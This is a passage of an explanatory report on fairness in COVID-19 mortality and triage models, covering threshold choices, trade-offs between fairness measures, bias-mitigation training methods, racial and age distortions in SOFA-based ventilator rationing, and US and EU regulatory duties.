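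The 85% requirement may also explain most of the narrower gap. One of the mortality models had a sensitivity of 55% for men and 40% for women, and separate thresholds raised both to 96%. If the scores of patients who died follow a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes, a single lower threshold that catches 96% of all deaths would catch about 97% of deaths among men and 94% among women. The gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 3 simply because both figures are close to 100%. Li and colleagues do not report results for a single lower threshold, which would show how much separate thresholds added.

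Raising sensitivity also increased false positives. A rough calculation, again using bell curves, suggests that raising it from 0.527 to 0.955 at this AUC would increase the share of survivors flagged from about 1.5% to almost 30%. Among 1,000 patients, 65 of whom die, the model would correctly flag 28 more of those who die and wrongly flag about 260 more survivors.

Separate thresholds also mean that patients with the same risk get different care. Suppose a model is well calibrated for both sexes, and doctors act at 10% for women and 20% for men. They would then treat a woman with a 15% risk but not a man with the same risk. In net benefit terms, the doctors count a false alarm as a ninth of a correctly flagged death among women and a quarter among men. This can be reasonable if the treatment works better or does less harm in women. If the lower threshold is instead meant to compensate for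 a model that underestimates women's risk, it is better to recalibrate the model for women, which also corrects the risk estimate that doctors see.

### Why the aims conflict

Equal sensitivity is only one possible aim. A hospital may also want a flag to indicate the same risk of death in each group, and survivors in each group to have the same chance of a false alarm. It generally cannot have all three. Suppose 20% of older patients and 2% of younger patients die, and the model flags 80% of the patients who die in each group.

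| | Older patients | Younger patients, flags equally reliable | Younger patients, false alarms equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deaths | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Deaths flagged | 160 | 16 | 16 |
| Survivors flagged | 160 | 16 | 196 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% | 7.5% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 1.6% | 20% |

If half the flagged patients in each group die, the model flags as many survivors as deaths. That is 160 of 800 older survivors but only 16 of 980 younger ones. For a group with death rate p, the false positive rate follows from the other two measures:

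$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity but different outcome prevalence (p), their false positive rates will differ. To equalise those rates, the hospital would have to flag another 180 younger survivors.

*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) credits the general result to 2016 papers by Kleinberg and co-workers and by Chouldechova. It holds unless the groups have equal outcome rates or the model predicts perfectly. Kleinberg's team proved a version for predicted risks in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A model that is calibrated in each group generally cannot also have the same average predicted risk across groups both among survivors and among those who died. It also cannot give whole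 groups the same average risk when their death rates differ.

The conflict is smaller when the groups' death rates are closer. At Montefiore, 20.0% of White patients and 16.2% of Hispanic patients died. With the PPV and sensitivity from the example, their false positive rates would be 20% and 15.5%.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. The age example supports this, because a larger share of older survivors get false alarms mainly because more of them were in danger. But the argument depends on recorded death rates reflecting illness. If one group dies more often because it gets worse care, its survivors also get more false alarms, and the hospital can't dismiss that gap as a mathematical necessity.

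### Corrections during training

Researchers can also build fairness into a model's training. The simplest method is reweighting, which makes errors on patients from small groups count more. If a group makes up 10% of the data, counting each of its patients nine times as much as any other patient gives the group the same total weight as everyone else combined.

Adversarial training uses two models. One predicts the patient's outcome, and the other, the adversary, predicts the patient's ethnicity from that prediction. The first model is trained to predict the outcome accurately while making ethnicity as hard as possible for the adversary to predict.

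*Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning* (Yang, Soltan and colleagues, 2023) compared these methods with the team's own, which uses reinforcement learning. Their model earns a reward for each correct prediction, and a larger one for patients from less common ethnic groups. The task was to detect COVID-19 in patients arriving at emergency departments, not to predict outcomes. The team trained the models on 18,687 patients in Oxford and tested them on 38,964 at three other English hospital groups, aiming for 90% sensitivity. The table shows the standard deviation in sensitivity between ethnic groups, in percentage points, followed by the share of uninfected patients flagged.

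| Method | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 6.6; 36.9% | 6.9; 33.3% | 5.9; 19.7% |
| With reweighting | 5.6; 35.0% | 7.0; 27.5% | 5.7; 16.6% |
| Adversarial training | 5.0; 40.5% | 7.2; 36.3% | under 0.1; 22.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.7; 48.8% | 5.7; 42.6% | 3.0; 30.9% |

Reweighting barely changed the variation for neural networks. For boosted trees it increased the variation at all three sites, including a rise from 13.3 to 21.4 points in Portsmouth. Giving a few patients more weight adds no information about their group, and it can make a model overfit to those patients.

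Adversarial training reduced the variation in two of the three places and slightly increased false alarms in all three. Its near-perfect result in Bedfordshire is probably luck, since the confidence intervals imply only about 140 infected patients there, split between several ethnic groups. Reinforcement learning reduced the variation everywhere, but in Portsmouth it flagged 12 more of every 100 uninfected patients than the ordinary network did. The team left out patients whose ethnicity was unknown, mixed or "other", so the study doesn't show how either method affects them.

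Yang and colleagues also predicted the discharge status of intensive care patients, which is closer to the outcomes that COVID-19 models predict. Adversarial training did not help there. With it, sensitivity varied by 4.0 points between ethnic groups, compared with 3.3 for the ordinary network.

A third method gives each group its own model but fits all the models together. Do, Nandi and colleagues (2021), in *A Joint Fairness Model with Applications to Risk Predictions for Under-represented Populations*, choose the weights that minimise

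$$-\sum_k \frac{1}{n_k}\,\ell_k(\beta_k) \;+\; P_{\text{fair}} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j<k} \lVert \beta_j - \beta_k \rVert_1 \;+\; P_{\text{sparse}}$$

For group k, β is the set of weights, n is the number of patients and ℓ measures how well the model fits them. Dividing by n stops large groups from dominating. The fairness penalty P_fair grows when average scores differ between groups, either among survivors or among patients who died. The third term penalises differences between the groups' weights, so a small group's weights stay close to the others' unless its own data clearly support different ones. The last term removes predictors of little use.

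The team tested the method on 11,594 patients in New York aged 50 and over, 1,242 of whom died. The method used only information from before the infection. The table gives average AUCs over ten random splits of the data.

| Model | 50–64 | 65–74 | 75–84 | 85 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each age group | 0.838 | 0.773 | 0.709 | 0.649 |
| One ordinary model | 0.855 | 0.786 | 0.735 | 0.659 |
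| One model with a fairness penalty | 0.847 | 0.774 | 0.728 | 0.660 |
| Joint fairness model | 0.852 | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.672 |

Fully separate models did worst in every age group, which is further evidence against splitting hospital data. Adding a fairness penalty to a single model narrowed the gap between the youngest and oldest patients, but almost entirely by making predictions worse for the younger ones. The joint model did better, though its largest gain over the ordinary model, in patients aged 85 and over, was only 0.013. Each test set had about 90 deaths in that group, so the gain could be due to chance.

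The joint model's weights are also useful for comparing risk factors across ages. A higher body mass index raised the predicted risk for patients under 75, but the effect weakened with age and reversed among the oldest. Only 0.6% of people aged 50 to 64 had dementia, too few for a separate model to detect its effect, but the joint model could also use data from the older groups.

One drawback is extra tuning, since four groups require six settings and the ordinary model requires one. The fairness penalty can also harm calibration. It pushes the model to give surviving 55-year-olds and 90-year-olds similar scores, although 4% of the youngest group and 33% of the oldest died. A hospital would therefore have to check calibration in each age group before using the model.

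### Ethnicity and deprivation as predictors

A model can also treat groups differently by using ethnicity or deprivation as an input. Qcovid uses both, while the 4C Mortality Score uses neither. According to *Common protocol for validation of the QCOVID algorithm*, Qcovid has 40 inputs, including housing category and the Townsend deprivation score. England's Chief Medical Officer commissioned the model, which informed government guidance on shielding.

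The main argument for including group characteristics in a model is that they make its predictions more accurate. Suppose 15% of patients from poor areas die, compared with 10% of patients from other areas whose records look the same. If the groups are equally large, a model that leaves out deprivation predicts a 12.5% risk of death for everyone. Doctors who treat patients only when the predicted risk is at least 14% would then treat nobody, although they would want to treat the patients from poor areas if they knew the true risks. Soltan and colleagues want admission tools to take deprivation into account, and point out that ethnic minorities made up 34% of critically ill COVID-19 patients in Britain but only 14% of the population.

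The argument against using different thresholds or models is strongest for race and ethnicity. *Bias in medical AI* describes them as social categories that are poor proxies for genetic differences and may only stand in for deprivation. It recommends that researchers identify the underlying social or biological causes. Adjusting for race can also harm patients directly. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites work by Vyas and co-workers on equations that adjusted estimates of kidney function for race. The equations overestimated kidney function in Black patients, which contributed to delays in joining transplant waiting lists.

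*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (August 2026) compared models with and without race, using data from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and found that race was associated with differences in the predictions. The paper warns that including race may lead a model to underestimate some groups' chance of admission, and suggests that race may be more useful for checking a model than as an input. Beth Israel Deaconess admitted White emergency patients far more often than Black ones. If part of that gap reflects unequal decisions, a model given patients' race can reproduce it directly.

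The choice therefore depends largely on what the model predicts. When it predicts death instead of admission, ethnicity and deprivation can make it more accurate, but their weights also reflect exposure and care at the time, as results from Qcovid's two test periods suggest. Measuring these causes directly is better where possible. The Qcovid version for vaccinated people, described in *Risk prediction of covid-19 related death and hospital admission in adults*, kept ethnicity and deprivation but added the infection rate, so the model no longer had to estimate exposure from personal characteristics alone.

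Leaving ethnicity out of a model does not guarantee equal accuracy either, because other inputs can contain the same bias. One example is the score that most American hospitals planned to use to ration ventilators.

### When a high score counts against the patient

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, for a total of 0 to 24. American plans for extreme shortages, known as crisis standards of care, mostly rank patients by this score. Patients with low scores come first because they seem most likely to survive.

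Which error matters most depends on how the score is used. If a high score brings early treatment, the worst mistake is to miss a patient who will die, so equal sensitivity across groups is a sensible aim. When ventilators are rationed and patients with high scores are denied them, the worst mistake is to give a high score to a patient who would have survived, so the false positive rate matters more. Thresholds like those of Li and colleagues, which flag nearly everyone who might die, would be dangerous for this use.

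*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) tested whether SOFA overestimates Black patients' risk of death, using 111,885 intensive care stays from 2014 and 2015. Black and White patients had the same median score of 4. But among patients who scored below 6, the top priority group in a Pennsylvania plan, 2.7% of Black patients and 3.8% of White patients died. The score's kidney component contributed to the overestimate. It uses the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, which is on average higher in Black patients than in White patients with equal kidney function.

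Miller and colleagues estimate that in a severe shortage, Black patients would be wrongly denied top priority in up to 15.6% of their stays. That figure is probably too high. They raised the limit for Black patients by two points so that Black and White patients with priority would have the same average death rate. In their counts, among patients with 6 or 7 points, 9.4% of Black patients died, compared with 11.1% of White patients. The death rate among White patients rose to 16.6% at 8 points, so the difference between the groups was equivalent to about half a point at this level, before adjusting for hospital. Equalizing average death rates is a different aim from equalizing risk at the cut-off, and here it requires a much larger adjustment.

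Ashana and co-workers also found that SOFA overestimates deaths among Black patients. They estimated that 9.4% of these patients were wrongly denied top priority. Leaving creatinine out of the score reduced the error.

Studies from the pandemic are less consistent. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that Black patients at Yale's hospitals were more likely than White patients to score at least 6 points. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also found higher scores among Black patients, but they did not die significantly more often, which is consistent with the score overestimating their risk. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care* found no significant link between race and priority among 1,127 patients at two hospitals. Miller and colleagues point out that this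 last study did not check whether patients with the same priority survived equally often.

Even an accurate score can put one group at a disadvantage. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) analysed scores that six Boston-area hospitals gave 498 intensive care patients in spring 2020, in case ventilators ran out. The scores combined SOFA with other illnesses or life expectancy. Of the 79 Black patients, 12 (15.2%) were in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of all other patients. The scores ranked Black patients about as accurately (AUC 0.76) as White patients (AUC 0.78). But 72% of the Black patients had COVID-19, compared with 32% of the White patients, and priority did not differ by race among patients with COVID-19 or among those without it. The evidence is also weak because only 12 Black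 patients were in the lowest priority group.

The team also compared the score with a lottery, assuming that anyone denied a ventilator would die. If 30 of the 244 ventilated patients had to go without, the score would lead to 8 extra deaths and the lottery to 23. If 140 had to go without, the figures would be 76 and 88, a difference that could be due to chance. In that severe shortage, the score would lead to the deaths of 44% of the ventilated Black patients and 29% of the others. The lottery did not consistently help any racial group.

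### Age in triage scores

SOFA also leaves out age, and this causes larger errors than any found by race. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, studied 7,660 patients on life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals, 90% of them with COVID-19. At the ten hospitals used for testing, SOFA had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than a lottery. It predicted that 13% of patients under 40 and 14% of those over 80 would die, but the actual rates were 5% and 31%.

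Adding age to SOFA raised the AUC to 0.62 and largely corrected the predictions for each age group, but it helped less with race. Among Black patients at these hospitals, 12.0% died, while SOFA predicted 13.6% and the version with age predicted 13.4%. Hermsen and colleagues reject adding race to the score, because the hospital would then be ranking patients by race. They want to repair the score instead. Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) report in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* that Colorado did this in 2021, with a modified SOFA meant to reduce the distortion from creatinine.

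Herington and colleagues simulated a shortage with one ventilator for every two patients, using 3,707 admissions in Rochester, New York. Giving priority to younger patients saved about 29 more lives per 1,000 patients than a lottery, compared with 13 more under New York's SOFA-based plan. The age-based plan gave ventilators to 60% of Black patients, 65% of Hispanic patients and 47% of White patients, because the Black and Hispanic patients were younger on average. The New York plan treated the three groups almost equally. Plans that saved more lives produced larger differences between racial groups. In Rochester these differences favoured minority patients, the opposite of the result in Boston, so a hospital needs to run such a simulation on its own patients before adopting a plan.

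A revised score, SOFA-2, appeared in October 2025, but it still doesn't include age. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (Ellen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 64,015 intensive care patients in Boston. The AUC was 0.85 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 0.72 for those aged 75 and over. A predicted 20% risk of death corresponded to a real risk of about 14% in the youngest group and about 27% in the oldest. The AUC did not differ significantly between recorded racial groups. But 14% of patients had no recorded race, so hospitals could not have applied a race-based threshold or model to them. These patients died almost twice as often as the average patient, and much more often than the score predicted.

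## Which checks do standards and laws require?

Few of the checks in the earlier sections are compulsory. Research standards include most of them, but no law requires researchers to follow those standards. US hospitals that receive federal money must make reasonable efforts to keep their decision tools from discriminating, though it is unclear how strictly the government enforces this. The European Union has detailed rules on training data, but they won't apply to medical models until December 2027 at the earliest.

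### What the research standards ask

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for researchers who publish a prediction model or test one. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *TRIPOD+AI statement* to replace a 2015 version written mainly for regression models. It has 27 items, several of which concern differences between groups of patients. Researchers should report:

- known health inequalities between social groups
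- where the data came from and how representative they are
- whether they checked the data and assessed the outcome in the same way for every group
- how the test patients differ from the training patients
- the model's performance in key subgroups, with confidence intervals
- any recalibration, for all patients or for one group
- any method they used to make the model fairer, and their reasons

A team can comply with the checklist even if it does these checks poorly. The checklist does not specify which subgroups are key or how many deaths the data must include for each, and a team that lacks some information only has to report that. Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist does not measure a study's quality.

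PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of prediction models. It updates the tool that Wynants and colleagues used in their review of the pandemic's models, and more than 50 of that review's authors answered a survey about what to change. Reviewers answer 16 questions about how a team built a model and 18 about how the team tested it. They then rate the quality of the development and the risk of bias in the test results.

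Some of the questions would expose faults described in earlier sections. They cover whether the choice of participants produced a representative dataset and whether researchers measured predictors and outcomes in the same way for everyone. Another is whether a team that changed the balance of deaths and survivors in its training data then recalibrated the model. This would raise a concern about the Delhi mortality model, since Bhatia and colleagues report no recalibration.

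Reviewers also judge applicability, meaning whether the patients, predictors and outcome match the use they have in mind. A well-made model can still be a poor match for a particular hospital. But none of the 34 questions is directly about whether a team tested the model in each social group. Moons and colleagues say that fairness is part of the whole tool, so assessing it depends largely on how carefully the reviewer looks for it.

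### How often researchers comply

In *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026) checked 53 studies of COVID-19 models against reporting checklists. On average, the 22 machine-learning studies met 28.4% of the TRIPOD+AI items that applied to them. The 31 studies of conventional models met 38.1% of the items in the older checklist.

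All 53 studies appeared between 2020 and 2023, before TRIPOD+AI existed, so the first figure shows what information is missing rather than how many researchers ignored the standard. The two figures are also hard to compare because the newer checklist requires more. For example, 90% of the conventional studies met the item on data sources, compared with 23% of the machine-learning studies, but only the newer version of that item covers how representative the data are.

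None of the machine-learning studies fully met the item on reporting performance with confidence intervals and for key subgroups. Some may still have given subgroup results, because a study got credit only if it met every part of an item. The review did not score the items on health inequalities and fairness methods.

Reviews of other medical models did score them:

| Review | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
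| *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* | 36 | 1 considered health inequalities |
| *Risk prediction models for postoperative infections in patients with hip fractures* | 17 | None reported health inequalities or fairness methods |
| *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* (oesophageal cancer) | 30 | 5 considered fairness |

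Journals could require the checklist, but few do. Only four of the 53 COVID-19 studies appeared in journals that recommended the original TRIPOD to authors, and only seven included a completed checklist.

### United States: a rule for software companies

HTI-1, the first of two main federal rules, comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). It took effect on 11 March 2024, according to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule*. The rule applies to companies that sell certified health software, such as electronic record systems.

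A company that supplies a predictive tool as part of that software must give users a set of facts about the tool, often called a model card. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that these facts should help users judge whether the tool is fair, valid and safe. The rule's definition of a predictive tool includes any model that learns relationships from training data to make predictions, so it would cover both boosted trees and logistic regressions such as the 4C score.

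The rule applies only to software companies, and only for the tools they supply, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes. It therefore does not cover a model that a hospital builds for itself or a score that doctors take from a journal article.

ONC has proposed to end the model-card duty. According to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the HTI-5 proposal would remove 34 of the 60 certification requirements and revise seven, including the one that requires model cards. Holland & Knight (2026) report that this revision, which would also end the duty to manage a predictive tool's risks, would apply as soon as ONC publishes a final rule. Some other requirements would last until January 2027. The model-card duty stands until a final rule replaces it, so a hospital that relies on these cards should check the rule's status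 before it signs a contract.

### United States: a rule for hospitals

The second rule applies directly to hospitals. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly all US hospitals. In a 2024 rule published on GovInfo, the Department of Health and Human Services added a provision (§ 92.210) on tools that support decisions about patient care.

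Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk that using those tools leads to discrimination. The American College of Radiology gives the compliance date as 1 May 2025.

This rule covers models that a hospital builds itself, because it applies to how hospitals use a tool, regardless of who made it. According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, it also covers tools that aren't software, such as triage flowcharts, so a paper plan for rationing ventilators would count.

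In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The department's notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include the one on decision tools, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. Enforcement is less certain. The American College of Radiology points to changing policy priorities, a reorganisation of the department and the removal of several online compliance resources.

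The rule has two gaps that matter for pandemic models. Poverty is not a protected characteristic, so a hospital can comply without checking whether its model underestimates risk for patients from poor areas. The duty to identify tools also depends on their inputs, so a model that uses oximeter readings but not race, sex or age could be missed, even if the readings are less accurate for patients with darker skin. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but someone would first have to discover the problem.

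The FDA has a narrower role because it reviews only software that counts as a medical device. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices advises manufacturers to report performance by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. Like the agency's draft on pulse oximeters, this guidance is not legally binding. US law excludes some software from the definition of a device, mainly tools that let doctors check the basis of a recommendation themselves. A simple points score may qualify for that exclusion more easily than a model with hundreds of decision trees.

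### European Union: permission now, duties later

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Developers ("providers" in the Act) must use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and account for where and in what setting the system will be used. They must also look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that providers outside the EU have the same duties if they put a system on the EU market.

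These duties come close to requiring the data audit described earlier, but they do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law, postponed them in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The regulation's stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and the national bodies meant to supervise compliance were late.

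Either date could apply to a mortality model. The earlier date applies if the model is used to triage emergency patients, which is on the Act's list of stand-alone uses. The later date applies if the model counts as a medical device and needs an outside safety assessment. Before then, the Commission may also limit the duties on medical devices, which it can do where existing product law protects people equally well.

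Hospitals that build their own models are not automatically exempt, because the Act also treats an organisation as a provider if it develops a system and puts it into service for its own use. It is less clear whether they are exempt when a model counts as a medical device, because EU device law has lighter rules for devices that hospitals make and use themselves.

The amended Act's rules on using sensitive data to address bias already apply. EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data, including data on ethnicity and health. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data, in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force extend this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, such as hospitals, and to providers and users of other AI systems.

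A hospital in the EU may therefore test a model by ethnic group, but the Act does not yet require anyone to do so. The hospital may use these data only where strictly necessary, and it must still follow the original safeguards, which include deleting the data once the bias has been corrected and not passing them to other parties. The ban on passing on data makes small groups harder to study, because hospitals often need to pool their records to have enough deaths to analyse. Pooling would need another legal basis, such as the rules for scientific research. Income and postcode are not sensitive data in this sense, so checking a model by deprivation is legally easier.

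### A new epidemic, week three

Suppose a hospital is three weeks into a local outbreak of a new virus and adopts a mortality model from a country where the outbreak began earlier. The hospital has admitted 60 patients. Six have died, 24 have gone home and 30 are still in hospital. The model predicted nine deaths among the 60.

The table shows which checks the hospital or its supplier would have to make under the US rules and the AI Act as they stood in late 2026. It leaves out device law, which may require approval before use but allows emergency exceptions.

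| Check | US hospital with federal funding | EU hospital | Possible in week three? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out whether the model uses race, sex or age | Compulsory, within reason | Voluntary | Yes |
| Reduce the risk of discrimination | Compulsory, within reason | Voluntary | Partly |
| Get facts about the training patients from the supplier | Compulsory for the supplier only if the model is part of certified software | Voluntary until 2027 or 2028 | Yes, if the supplier has them |
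| Compare the age, severity and laboratory kits of local and training patients | No specific duty | Voluntary | Yes |
| Compare predicted and actual deaths | No specific duty | Voluntary | Only roughly |
| Test the model by ethnicity or deprivation | No specific duty | Voluntary | No |

The most useful checks at this stage don't require data on deaths. A doctor and a laboratory manager could find out in an afternoon whether the hospital measures all the model's inputs and whether its LDH kit has the same normal range as the one used abroad. Both checks would have revealed problems with using the Wuhan rule in Delhi. Neither the US rules nor the AI Act specifically requires a hospital to do them.

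Comparing deaths with predictions is nearly meaningless while 30 patients are still in hospital. Six deaths against nine predicted gives an observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio of 0.67, but the ratio will rise to 1 if three of those patients die and to 2 if 12 die.

Testing by subgroup is impossible, even if the law requires it. If two of the six deaths were among patients from the poorest areas and the model flagged one of them, its sensitivity for that group would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 91%. Recalibration also has to wait, because the results of Ma and colleagues suggest that estimating a new intercept may require 1,000 patients or more. Even if admissions doubled every week, this hospital would not reach 1,000 patients until about week seven, and would have to wait longer to learn how many had died.

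The hospital also cannot rely on the supplier for better evidence, because the foreign team may have only a few weeks' more data. A complete model card would at least show how limited the evidence is, for example that the training data included 40 deaths, all at one hospital.

### The case for lighter duties

Regulators in the United States and Europe have cited the burden of compliance. ONC says its proposal would reduce costs for software developers and health care providers. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, ONC also argues that nobody has shown model cards to be clinically useful. This is a fair point, since a card helps patients only if someone reads it and acts on it. But there was little time to collect such evidence, because HTI-1 took effect in March 2024 and law firms were already describing its proposed removal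 in January 2026.

Delay is a stronger argument against requiring checks before use in an epidemic. If hospitals had to prove that a model works in every group before using it, they could not use any model during the first wave. Doctors would then rely on their own judgement or on older scores, so a ban on untested models is safer only if these work better than the models would. One such score, CURB65, did badly for ethnic minority patients in Birmingham.

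Small hospitals also record too few deaths in some patient groups to test a model reliably, and money alone cannot solve this. Suppose a hospital has 40 deaths a year from a disease, eight of them among patients from the poorest areas. It would take more than 12 years to observe 100 deaths in that group. If a law required this hospital to publish its own subgroup results, they would mostly reflect chance.

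### The case for stricter duties

The main argument for making checks mandatory is that voluntary reporting has not worked. Of the 83 studies in the sepsis, hip fracture and oesophageal cancer reviews, only six addressed inequalities or fairness in any way, though the reviews did not all count the same thing. Researchers and companies have little reason to look for a fault that would make their model less attractive.

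Hospitals also depend on developers for facts they can't find out themselves, such as who was in the training data. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* describes the model-card requirement as narrow but one of the only federal transparency rules for AI in health care. Removing it would make the anti-discrimination rule harder to follow, because hospitals would struggle to identify tools that use race or age if developers didn't have to disclose the tools' inputs.

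Cost can also be a reason to place a duty on developers. If 500 hospitals use the same model, one description from the company replaces 500 separate investigations, and small hospitals gain the most.

These arguments mostly concern different checks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Describing the training data and listing the inputs are cheap and quick, so the case for requiring both is strong even in an emergency. Subgroup tests need data on many deaths, so a sensible duty to run them would start only once a region or a group of hospitals has enough data, and would apply to all its hospitals jointly. Neither the US rules nor the AI Act sets such a starting point.

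Hospitals can also demand more than the law does. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) advises hospital leaders to set up oversight before using an AI tool, demand transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical work and make disparities visible. The article provides a checklist to use before buying a tool, sample contract clauses and a tiered approach for small and safety-net systems. Even if ONC abolishes model cards, a contract can require the information they contain.

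This viewpoint article does not test whether such measures reduce bias, and Runquist acknowledges that most of the evidence concerns bias against Black patients. Contract clauses also depend on bargaining power. A large hospital chain can refuse to buy a model without subgroup results, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever model comes with its record system. A hospital that uses a foreign research team's free model early in an epidemic may have no contract at all.
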